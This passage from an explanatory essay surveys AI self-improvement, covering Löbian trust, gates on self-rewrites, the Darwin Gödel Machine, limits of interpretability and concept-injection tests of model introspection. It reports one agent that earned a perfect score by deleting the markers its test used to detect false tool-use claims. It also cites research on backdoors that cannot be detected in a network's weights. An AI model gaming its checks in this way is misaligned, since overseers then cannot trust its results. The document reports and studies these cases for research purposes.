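The obstacle also affects real agents, which can only search for proofs up to some length. In 2019 the mathematician Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives this statement of the theorem. Suppose a system can prove the following for every sufficiently large k: if a statement about k has a proof of at most k symbols, then the statement is true. The system can then prove the statement itself for every sufficiently large k, using at most k symbols. A general guarantee of this kind is therefore just as hard to get for proofs of limited length.

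The same theorem can help two agents trust each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does better still by betraying the other. Suppose a program reads its opponent's code, searches for a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. When it plays against a copy of itself, neither copy can simulate the other to the end, but their code guarantees that they cooperate if there is a proof of at most k symbols that they will. By Critch's theorem, such a proof exists when k is large enough, so both copies find it and cooperate.

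Each program relies on one statement about one game and doesn't have to prove that the other's reasoning is sound. This statement happens to be self-fulfilling, meaning that a proof of it makes it true, whereas a proof that an action at a chemical plant is safe doesn't make the action safe.

### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which concerns proof, doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this observation. It says that an earlier version of an agent trusts a later one if it wouldn't prefer to modify the later one, given the chance. The paper describes its results as mathematical sketches.

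Demski and colleagues' simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning what it would do in every situation. They assume that only the agent's outward behaviour affects its rewards. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy then produces the same outward behaviour without it and earns the same rewards, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because the agent makes a single choice and no earlier version has to trust a later one. They want results that hold even when the agent can't predict what its successor will do.

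They therefore also study an agent that chooses one action at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it does better on average by choosing red. An agent that foresaw this would want to modify itself. Demski and colleagues can rule this out by assuming that the agent never fails to coordinate with itself in this way, but they call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then replace it with more detailed assumptions about how the agent reasons about its own choices.

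The logical inductor described earlier develops a fuller form of trust in its later beliefs, but how long this takes is unknown. In both cases, the agent gives up the guarantee, so it can mistakenly approve of its successor.

Heuristic arguments fall between proof and experience. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) aims to formalise the habit of treating two things as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Suppose a successor causes an accident only if two safeguards fail on the same day, and each fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are unrelated, an accident happens on about one day in a million, and the parent can use that figure until someone finds a reason to think they are related. If both safeguards turn out to use the same power supply, the risk may be close to one in a thousand.

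Such estimates are much easier to find than proofs, but they can be completely wrong. For example, 2 and 3 are the only consecutive whole numbers that are both prime, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. About one in ln(n) of the whole numbers near n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we used only this density and treated neighbouring numbers as independent, we would conclude that there are almost certainly infinitely many such pairs. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good general method for making these estimates should have, and they knew of no method with all six.

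### A program that simulates and edits itself

In their July 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues base self-rewriting on the recursion theorem instead of on proof. They extend the self-simulating introspection program described earlier with an evaluator, which assesses the simulated run, and a modifier, which uses the assessment to write a new version of the program. The recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. If the evaluator accepts only proofs of Schmidhuber's target theorem, and the modifier searches for such proofs, the program makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine.

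They also prove that no part of the program is beyond its reach. The hardest part to replace is the part that does the editing. The program can replace it safely in three steps:

1. It stores the new editor as data that it doesn't yet run.
2. It changes the setting that determines where the next run starts, so that the new editor takes over.
3. The new editor overwrites the old one.

According to their theorem, a self-editing program can reach any source code in a finite number of rewrites. In the proof, the program counts through every possible text in a spare part of its code until it reaches the desired one, then installs it. For a text of 1,000 bits, this could take about 10^301 rewrites. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier designed for counting. A deterministic program with a different modifier follows a single path, and if its modifier changes nothing,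 the program stays the same. The theorem therefore shows that the design permits any rewrite, but does not guarantee that a given program will ever make it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a safety rule written into a program can't be guaranteed from within, because some series of rewrites removes it, so something outside the program must enforce it. Outside enforcement is sensible, but a particular program may still have a modifier that provably never changes the rule.

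Zhang and colleagues also conclude from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every possible new version of a self-improving system, whether it performs well enough. They therefore have the evaluator judge only a limited number of simulated steps.

### Gates that accept or reject a rewrite

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a self-improving system cannot have an automatic gate that always finishes, accepts every proposed version that is a real improvement, and rejects all others. Suppose the current program outputs 0 on a certain input and a better program would output 1. By the recursion theorem, there is a proposed version that runs the gate on itself and outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. This version is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way.

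Moser and colleagues also prove three related results:

- A gate can't escape by tossing coins, even if it may be wrong up to a third of the time. A deterministic program could try every sequence of tosses and take the likelier answer.
- An easier task is also impossible in general. The gate no longer judges every proposal, but only has to pick out one improvement from a list that contains one.
- If the gate considers a limited number of proposals and judges each by a run of limited length, it can always find one that scores better on those runs, provided that the proposals include one. But there are series of updates in which this score rises every time while true performance falls every time.

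A gate can avoid the contradiction by sometimes rejecting a good version, as the Gödel machine does when it ignores changes it can't prove useful. Gumbau Mezquita adds that the same undecidability arises at each level of a tower of self-modifying supervisors, but this too is a result about all possible systems, not one particular tower.

### Tests instead of proofs

In practice, self-improving systems use tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues in 2025, starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. A language model reads the records of that agent's failures and suggests an improvement, which the agent then makes in its own code. If the new agent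 can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The underlying model stayed the same, so the gain came from the code around it. For example, the agents had added better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to produce several solutions and choose between them.

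The system could read and change all of this surrounding code. It couldn't change the model's weights, and it didn't need to know how they worked.

Later systems changed how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) rates an agent by how well its descendants do, because a high-scoring agent doesn't always produce good successors. Its best agent matched the best checked results of human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of similar problems. Zhang and colleagues report that in the Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026), the evaluators evolve alongside the agents.

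The weakness of tests also showed up in practice. Researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims. The fault remained despite the higher score, as in the series of updates that Moser and colleagues describe.

Tests also have limited precision. If an agent solves about half of 200 problems, chance alone makes its score vary by about 3.5 percentage points, so a single run can't reliably detect a one-point improvement.

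### AI's share in building AI

Zhang and colleagues argue that self-improving language models soon stop improving. They cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models gained little after a few rounds of criticising their own answers and often got worse without outside feedback. But those studies tested closed loops with fixed weights, whereas AI developers use their models in a much larger process that includes people, outside tests and the training of new models.

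Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's October securities filing, as reported by Infobae that month. In the third quarter, code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line.

Claude's share of research is smaller but has grown quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

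The way Claude helps build its successors is closer to Good's original idea than to Yudkowsky's seed AI. The training process sets the successors' weights, and neither Claude nor the engineers have to understand what each weight does.

### How much a system must know to rewrite itself

An AI can rewrite its own code without knowing it completely. Suppose an AI wants to replace its sorting routine with a faster one. It needs a proof that the two routines return the same list for every input, and that the rest of its code uses nothing from the routine except that list. It doesn't need to know what the rest of the code does with the list.

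A parent can also avoid the Löbian obstacle by proving that its successor will take the same actions it would have taken itself, because it then doesn't have to prove that those actions are safe. Such a successor is as trustworthy as its parent, but it also inherits the parent's mistakes. Schmidhuber similarly allows the machine to rewrite itself once it has proved that the change won't make things worse.

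An AI can't use this method to justify new weights that are meant to make it behave differently. For those, it has to rely on tests or on a proof about a narrower property, such as never deleting a certain file. Either way, it will reject some good changes or accept some bad ones, but it can still improve.

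## Reading learned weights

The futurist idea of an AI reading its own source code comes from ordinary software, which programmers divide into named parts, each written to do a particular job. A skilled reader can therefore recover much of the design from the code. But a basic version of the program that runs a language model fits in a few hundred lines, and most of the model's behaviour depends on its weights.

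Training produced the weights, which no person wrote, through a long series of small adjustments. Each adjustment was meant to reduce the model's errors on some examples, whether or not a reader could follow the result. In *AI interpretability is further along than I thought*, the blogger Goedecke points out that people can list the interactions of a model's billions of weights, but the list doesn't explain why the model made a decision. Similarly, a list of a billion firing neurons wouldn't explain why a person made a decision.

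### A file too long to read

A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 terabytes. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model's context is the most text it can process at once. If each weight takes three tokens to write out, all the weights come to 3 trillion tokens, which would fill a million-token context three million times. At 10,000 tokens a second, reading them would take about nine and a half years. A thousand copies of the model could finish in three and a half days, but each would have read only a thousandth of the weights.

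To examine its own weights, a model has to open the file that stores them, just as it would to examine another model's weights. The computer uses the weights to calculate every word of the model's output, but they aren't part of the text the model receives.

A model can use tools to overcome most of the difficulty of reading its weights. It can write a short program that searches all 2 terabytes for the largest weights, and reading that much data from a disk at 5 gigabytes a second takes under seven minutes. It can estimate the average weight quite precisely from a random sample of 10,000 weights. It can also work through the file in pieces and keep a summary of each.

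Even if the model learns in this way that the average weight is close to zero and that one particular weight is −0.0137, it doesn't know what that weight does. It could change the weight and run the network again, but it would probably see no difference, because a huge number of weights contribute to each answer.

A much smaller network shows what is missing. It has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. One neuron calculates a − b and another b − a. Each replaces a negative result with 0, and the network adds the two results. Its six weights are 1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1. A reader who works through the four possible cases can replace these numbers with a sentence saying that the network outputs 1 if its inputs differ and 0 if they match.

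Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find such descriptions for networks with millions or billions of weights. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026), quotes a passage that compares this to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

### Circuits

Researchers usually explain a network one behaviour at a time. A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons, or of the connections between them, that should produce a behaviour on its own. For example, a language model that reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers have found circuits for this task in several small language models.

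One way to test a proposed circuit is to run the model on an altered prompt, then restore only the circuit's connections to the values they had on the original prompt. If the circuit accounts for the behaviour, the model's preference for the right answer should return. Suppose that preference is 4 on the original prompt, −1 on the altered one, and 3.25 after the connections are restored. Restoring them has recovered 4.25 of the 5 points lost, so the circuit's "faithfulness" is 85 per cent. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used 85 per cent as the threshold in a search for the circuits that handle the concept of animacy. The largest models it studied had about 4 billion weights, and the search method came with no guarantee.

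*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size that the same search method had found, and in some pairs the circuit with the better score did worse on new inputs. In one group of such pairs, choosing by the score lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

A perfect score doesn't make a circuit the only explanation, either. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with six parts and two inputs, a and b:

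- Part 1 copies b.
- Parts 2 and 3 both copy a.
- Parts 4 and 5 both give 1 if a and b differ, and 0 otherwise.
- Part 6 always gives 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts give 1, and 0 otherwise. Parts 2 and 3 cancel out, as do parts 4 and 5, so the output always equals b. Part 1 is a circuit for this behaviour. Parts 2 and 4 together form another, because they compute b from a and whether the inputs differ. The two circuits share no parts, and both give the correct output on every input.

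*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour in much larger networks too. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits, so finding a circuit doesn't fully show what it computes.

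### How hard it is to find a circuit

The obvious way to find the smallest circuit is to try every set of neurons. A network with 31 neurons has about 2.1 billion such sets, and a computer that tests a million per second would finish in 36 minutes. Each additional neuron doubles the time. With 72 neurons, the same computer would need about 150 million years.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a better method could avoid this growth. They studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of the transformers behind today's language models, and proved that many versions of the problem of finding a circuit are NP-hard. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An efficient method for any NP-hard problem would give efficient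 methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

These tasks are NP-hard even for a single input:

- finding a circuit of at most a given size that gives the network's answer by itself
- finding a set of neurons of at most a given size whose removal changes the answer
- finding a set of at most a given size that brings about a chosen answer when its neurons take the values they had on another input

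An explanation that covers every input is even harder to find. A computer can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but to check it on all inputs, it has to show that no input makes the circuit and the network disagree, which can require an enormous search. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small circuit that works on every input is among the hardest problems in a class that computer scientists believe goes beyond NP. They think this partly explains why some circuits look right on test data but fail on other inputs.

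Probably no efficient method can solve the problem, even if the network has few layers or the requested circuit is small. Unless the usual assumptions about hard problems are wrong, an efficient method also can't guarantee a circuit with at most a fixed number of neurons more than the smallest one.

Other tasks are feasible, such as finding a circuit that gives the network's usual answer on one input, together with a single neuron that the circuit can't do without. If the neurons are switched off one by one, in any order, the network gives its usual answer at first but not once they are all off, so at some point switching off one more neuron changes the answer. A computer can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 20 runs for a million neurons. The neurons still on just before that point form the circuit, and the next one to be switched off is the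 one it can't do without. Many of the others may be doing nothing useful, so the circuit can be far larger than necessary.

A computer can also quickly find neurons that respond strongly to every example in one set and weakly to every example in another, such as pictures with and without dogs. It can check whether an answer stays the same no matter which neurons in a small group are removed. A group of 20 has about a million combinations to test.

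Like Rice's theorem, the hardness results concern the worst case. They imply that every efficient method will fail on some networks, but not that it will fail on a given trained network. Adolfi and colleagues allow that training might produce networks whose structure makes circuits easy to find, though they think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. Programmers can also translate the problem of finding a small circuit for a single input into a form that existing solvers can handle, and these solvers often do well on hard problems in practice.

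A network's maker can also deliberately make some of its behaviour hard to discover from the weights. Cryptography papers, most recently *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), show that under standard assumptions some planted behaviour can't be found efficiently, even by someone who can read every weight, although an exhaustive search would find it.

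### Circuits with guarantees

For small networks, researchers can now prove that a circuit's outputs closely match the full network's. Hadad and colleagues join the network and a candidate circuit into one larger network that gives both the same input. A verifier then tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. The proof covers every input in a small region around each of a few example images, which sampling cannot do. The method starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

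Hadad and colleagues compared this method with one that makes the same removals but tests them only on the sample images. They then checked how many of the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

| Network's task | Parts considered | Circuits that held up, sampling | Circuits that held up, proof | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 9.5% | 100% | 3 minutes |
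| Handwritten digits | 31 | 19.2% | 100% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 100% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 46.5% | 100% | 50 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second, and the proved circuits were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Proving a related guarantee, about what happens when the rest of the network takes different values, took up to 90 minutes per circuit.

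The digit network has 10,479 weights. A model with a trillion weights has about 95 million times as many, and the time needed for a proof can grow much faster than the size of the network. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that methods with formal guarantees still work only on small models, because proofs are hard to scale to modern transformers.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee that scales better. A circuit often changes when researchers swap a few of the examples they used to find it. To address this, the method runs an ordinary search on 1,000 random selections of the examples and keeps only the parts that turn up consistently. In the standard setting for image networks, each selection leaves out about 60 per cent of the examples, and a part has to appear in more than 95 per cent of the searches. The circuit then provably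 stays the same, with 99.9 per cent confidence, if someone adds, removes or replaces any one example. Other settings allow for more changes.

Anani and colleagues tested the method on image networks and on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with about 124 million weights. On three language tasks, the certified circuits had 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections than the ordinary ones and were just as accurate. The researchers expect the method to work on larger language models but haven't tested this. The method guarantees only stability, so a certified circuit can still leave out part of the mechanism.

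### How much researchers can explain

The home page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its interpretability research, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Two leading teams have since moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

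Lindsey doesn't present this as a proof that full understanding is impossible. One reason for the change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers increasingly and urgently need to inspect the internal values directly. The tools for this are improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that translates the values in a model's middle layers into the concepts they represent. Such a tool can show that a model represents Paris internally while it answers a question about France, even if the word "Paris" never appears in the answer. It doesn't show which weights produced that representation.

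Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire are much more optimistic about the weights themselves. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Many in the field had believed for years that networks do this because they have too few neurons. The best-known example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, had made sense to researchers. With later improvements in network design, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata writes that "we can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters", but calls the view a working hypothesis.

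A second Goodfire study supports part of this. As testingthewaters reports, the researchers switched off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role, and automatically written descriptions helped predict when a neuron would be active. The leading companies keep their models' designs secret, so nobody outside them knows whether the results carry over to those models.

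Even if they do, understanding most neurons is not enough to understand the model. A programmer can know what every instruction does and still miss a bug that depends on how the instructions interact. An average error can also hide rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous on one input in a million, removing the neurons responsible would hardly change the average.

As of late 2026, researchers can explain selected behaviours of large models and describe many of their neurons, but they can't explain a frontier model as a whole. Sun and Toneva note that the field has no precise standard for what counts as a valid explanation, so an estimate of the percentage of a model that has been explained would mean little.

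### Whether it helps to study one's own weights

Suppose two equally capable models receive the same file of weights, and one of them runs on those weights. The file gives neither model an advantage, because the other model can run the network on any input and record every value it computes. The hardness results also apply equally to both, because the difficulty depends only on the network.

A model may be better or worse than a different model at interpreting its own weights. It might find its own neurons easier to describe because it already uses the concepts they respond to. But if training has left it with a mistaken belief, it may not notice a problem in the neurons that produce the mistake, while a different model might.

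Researchers could test whether a model has an advantage in explaining its own weights by having models A and B each explain both sets. Suppose A scores 80 on its own weights and 70 on B's, while B scores 60 on A's and 70 on its own. A is better overall, but each model does better on its own weights than on the other's. Without a result like this, it is safer to assume that the more capable model will do better, whichever weights it studies. This experiment would not test whether a model can report on its internal values without opening the file that contains its weights.

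### Limits of cost and limits of logic

Logic does not impose any of these obstacles. A network has finitely many neurons, and there are finitely many inputs of any given length, so a search through every circuit and every input of that length always ends. Such a search can establish that a circuit is the smallest in its network for its task, although by Chaitin's limit a theory can't prove that a long program is the shortest for its task. By contrast, a consistent theory that meets Gödel's conditions can't prove its own consistency, however much time is available.

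A search that takes 150 million years is impossible in practice. Better methods can reduce the computation needed, and so can a better choice of what to study. Sun and Toneva developed a way to test whether two models solve a task by the same method without first knowing what that method is. On the task with John and Mary, language models matched closely within the Pythia and GPT-2 families, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.92, while the average between the families was 0.13. The largest Pythia model they tested has 2.8 billion weights and the smallest has 160 million, so for this task an AI could study the small one and apply what it learned to the large one.

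Developers can also design a network to be readable. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* describes work on "Transformer Programs", which restricts a network and its training so that the trained network can be converted into an ordinary program. An AI that builds its own successor could apply similar restrictions, if the successor still performed well enough.

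## Reporting one's own internal states

A language model might know something about its own processing without reading its own weights. When it reads a text, each layer calculates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. These activations affect every word of the model's answer, so the answer could in principle describe them.

Conversation alone can't settle whether an AI model reports its internal states accurately. Models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can produce convincing descriptions of thoughts whatever is happening inside them. Researchers therefore alter a model's activations in a known way, ask the model about its state, and compare its answer with the change they made.

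### Criteria for introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, set four conditions for calling a model's description of its own state introspective:

- **Accuracy.** The description is true.
- **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to say so is accurate, but its statement isn't grounded.
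- **Internality.** The influence doesn't run through the model's own earlier output. A model may notice strange replies earlier in a conversation and conclude that someone has tampered with it, but anybody reading the conversation could do the same.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers a fact about its state and doesn't merely turn the state into words. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that make a model say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and only then be pushed into saying "love". Until that word, the model had recognised nothing about itself.

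Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

Other researchers put more weight on privileged access. People have privileged access to their own hunger, for example, because they know they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while others have to infer it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) requires that a language model's internal state contain the information and that an observer who has only the model's input and output texts be unable to recover it reliably.

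Aoki and colleagues describe a case that fails this test. A model's sampling temperature controls how randomly it picks each word. In one study, a model correctly judged its own temperature after writing a sentence, but a later study found that it was judging by the sentence's style. It generally reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. A second model that saw the same text judged the temperature just as well.

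Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, regard privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection. The model must also have representations of its other representations. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow unusually large. The rule would often be right and would use information that isn't in the text, but it wouldn't monitor the state as such. By contrast, the definition in MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* requires only that a model's self-descriptions be accurate, causally connected to what they describe and privileged.

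### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment, which Anthropic published in October 2025, worked as follows:

1. Lindsey asked a model to talk about each of 50 randomly chosen words and recorded its activations just before it replied.
2. Subtracting the average activations for other words left a pattern that stood for the concept.
3. A new prompt told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.
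4. While the model answered, Lindsey added the pattern to its activations at one layer.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said it noticed an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the injection before using the word. The order matters because injecting "dust" makes a model more likely to say "dust", but this doesn't explain why the model would first say it had noticed something.

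Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. The best two, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the models never claimed to detect one, so their true rate of false claims is probably below 3 per cent. Models trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns them into assistants, often made false claims and did no better than chance.

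The model usually failed to detect weak injections. It also failed under strong ones, by talking about the concept instead of answering the question or by producing garbled text. After an injection of "ocean", the model once reported no injected thought but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

When Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, the model didn't answer yes more often, which suggests that injection doesn't just make it more inclined to say yes. The model might instead claim to detect an injection only as a way to mention the concept. But Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, so it could have mentioned the concept without making that claim.

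The explanation in the prompt made a large difference. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

In a different experiment, Lindsey tested whether a model uses its earlier activations without being asked to introspect. Lindsey replaced the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. The conversation was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the activations.

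Injection experiments show that changing a model's activations changes its report, but *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* points out that the change may affect the report without acting through the state the model describes. Similarly, opening a window may cool a room while the draught pushes down the pointer of a broken thermometer. The reading falls along with the temperature, but the draught caused it to fall.

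### Detecting a change without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of usable trials, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent at any layer. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one, of which there were 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

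Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and about three quarters of those answers were "apple". A model with partial access to the injected concept should make related mistakes, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They attribute correct answers to the injection itself, which makes the model more likely to say the word.

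They also placed the concept's name in the model's earlier reply as a hint. At one layer, this raised how often Qwen named the concept correctly from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent, while detection rose by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. If naming and detection came from a single process, the hint should have helped both about equally.

Some of the apparent detection was also false, because at many layers Qwen answered yes just as often when asked whether another model had received an injection. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where that didn't happen. Even there, at one setting, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time. It reported injections more often than this, so some of the effect remains.

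*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized open model from Google, detects injected thoughts. By default, the model answers no when asked about them, and certain features in its later layers, which the paper calls gates, produce that answer. Features in earlier layers respond to many kinds of unusual activation and switch the gates off. Mostly separate parts of the network, in later layers, produce the concept's name. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting and naming are different processes.

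The ability to detect an injection appears late in training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested versions of the open model OLMo saved at successive stages. The early versions claimed to detect injections whether or not there were any. The false claims almost disappeared after a stage in which the model learned from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Training on the better answers alone didn't have this effect.

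Training can also hide the ability. Removing the part of Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, but also raised false claims from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A small trained adjustment raised detection by 75 percentage points, even for concepts not used in the training, without meaningfully increasing false claims.

### Locating a change

Asking where a change happened avoids some problems with yes-or-no questions. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave models a text with ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of that token or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no output of its own to read. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, the results were:

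| Model | Right position, after an injection | "None", without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |

Random guessing among the positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. These are small models, but Zou and colleagues tested each model on the 300 concepts it had located best in earlier trials, so the scores reflect good conditions. The averages also hide failures. With one set of shuffled labels, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of trials without an injection.

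The researchers then found two small groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. "Gate heads" influence whether the model reports a position, and "router heads" help select which one. When the researchers gave the gate heads values from a run with one injected position and the router heads values from a run with another, the model usually reported the position from the router heads' run.

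However, locating a change may be quite easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of a model, OLMo 3 32B, with those of a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. They injected a pattern four times as large as a typical activation into the model's activations for one of nine sentences, and the model had to identify which sentence. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time and the model 11.1 per cent, which is chance. By the end of base-model training, the probe was right 99.1 per cent of the time and the model 89.6 per cent.

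The same probe method also worked to some extent on untrained networks with random weights. In one test it found the altered sentence 31.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.5 per cent without an injection. A large injection thus leaves a trace that almost any network of this kind will carry forward, and a model can learn to report that trace without a general ability to inspect itself.

### Tests that a model can pass from the input alone

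In another kind of test, researchers calculate a number from a model's activations on each sentence and use it to sort the sentences into two groups. They then show the model some sentences labeled by group and ask it to sort new ones. Because the groups come from the model's own activations, sorting the new sentences correctly looks like self-knowledge.

Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the sentences' words before any layer of the network had processed them. For groups based on the main pattern of variation in the activations, the classifiers matched or beat the models. For groups based on a moral distinction, the researchers replaced the distinction with an arbitrary one that the activations still encoded, and the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have got by always guessing the more common group. The earlier successes therefore don't show that the models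 have privileged access to their own internal states.

Aoki and colleagues applied the same standard to control. Lindsey had found that a model told to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence represented aquariums more strongly than one told not to think about them. But the word "aquariums" was in the instruction, so an observer could have guessed what would change. Aoki and colleagues instead made a model repeat one fixed sentence up to 50 times and scored each repetition on a feature of the model's activations, such as how positive they were. The model had to raise the score without knowing what it was based on.

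Four open models did not reliably shift the feature in the direction the score rewarded. On one set of sentences, the feature rose by similar amounts whether the score rewarded an increase, rewarded a decrease or was random. Some other settings showed real effects, but they were small and inconsistent. The classifiers that produced the scores were only about 73 per cent accurate, and this unreliable feedback made the test demanding.

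### Injection or a strange prompt

Injection experiments test privileged access, because the text stays the same. Singh and colleagues instead object that in Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual whenever there was an injection and normal otherwise, so a model that only detects that something is unusual would pass.

The researchers therefore added trials with no injection, in which a strange prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some correct detections and very few false ones, but both labelled many of the strange prompts as injections. When the researchers offered a separate answer for tampering with the text, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

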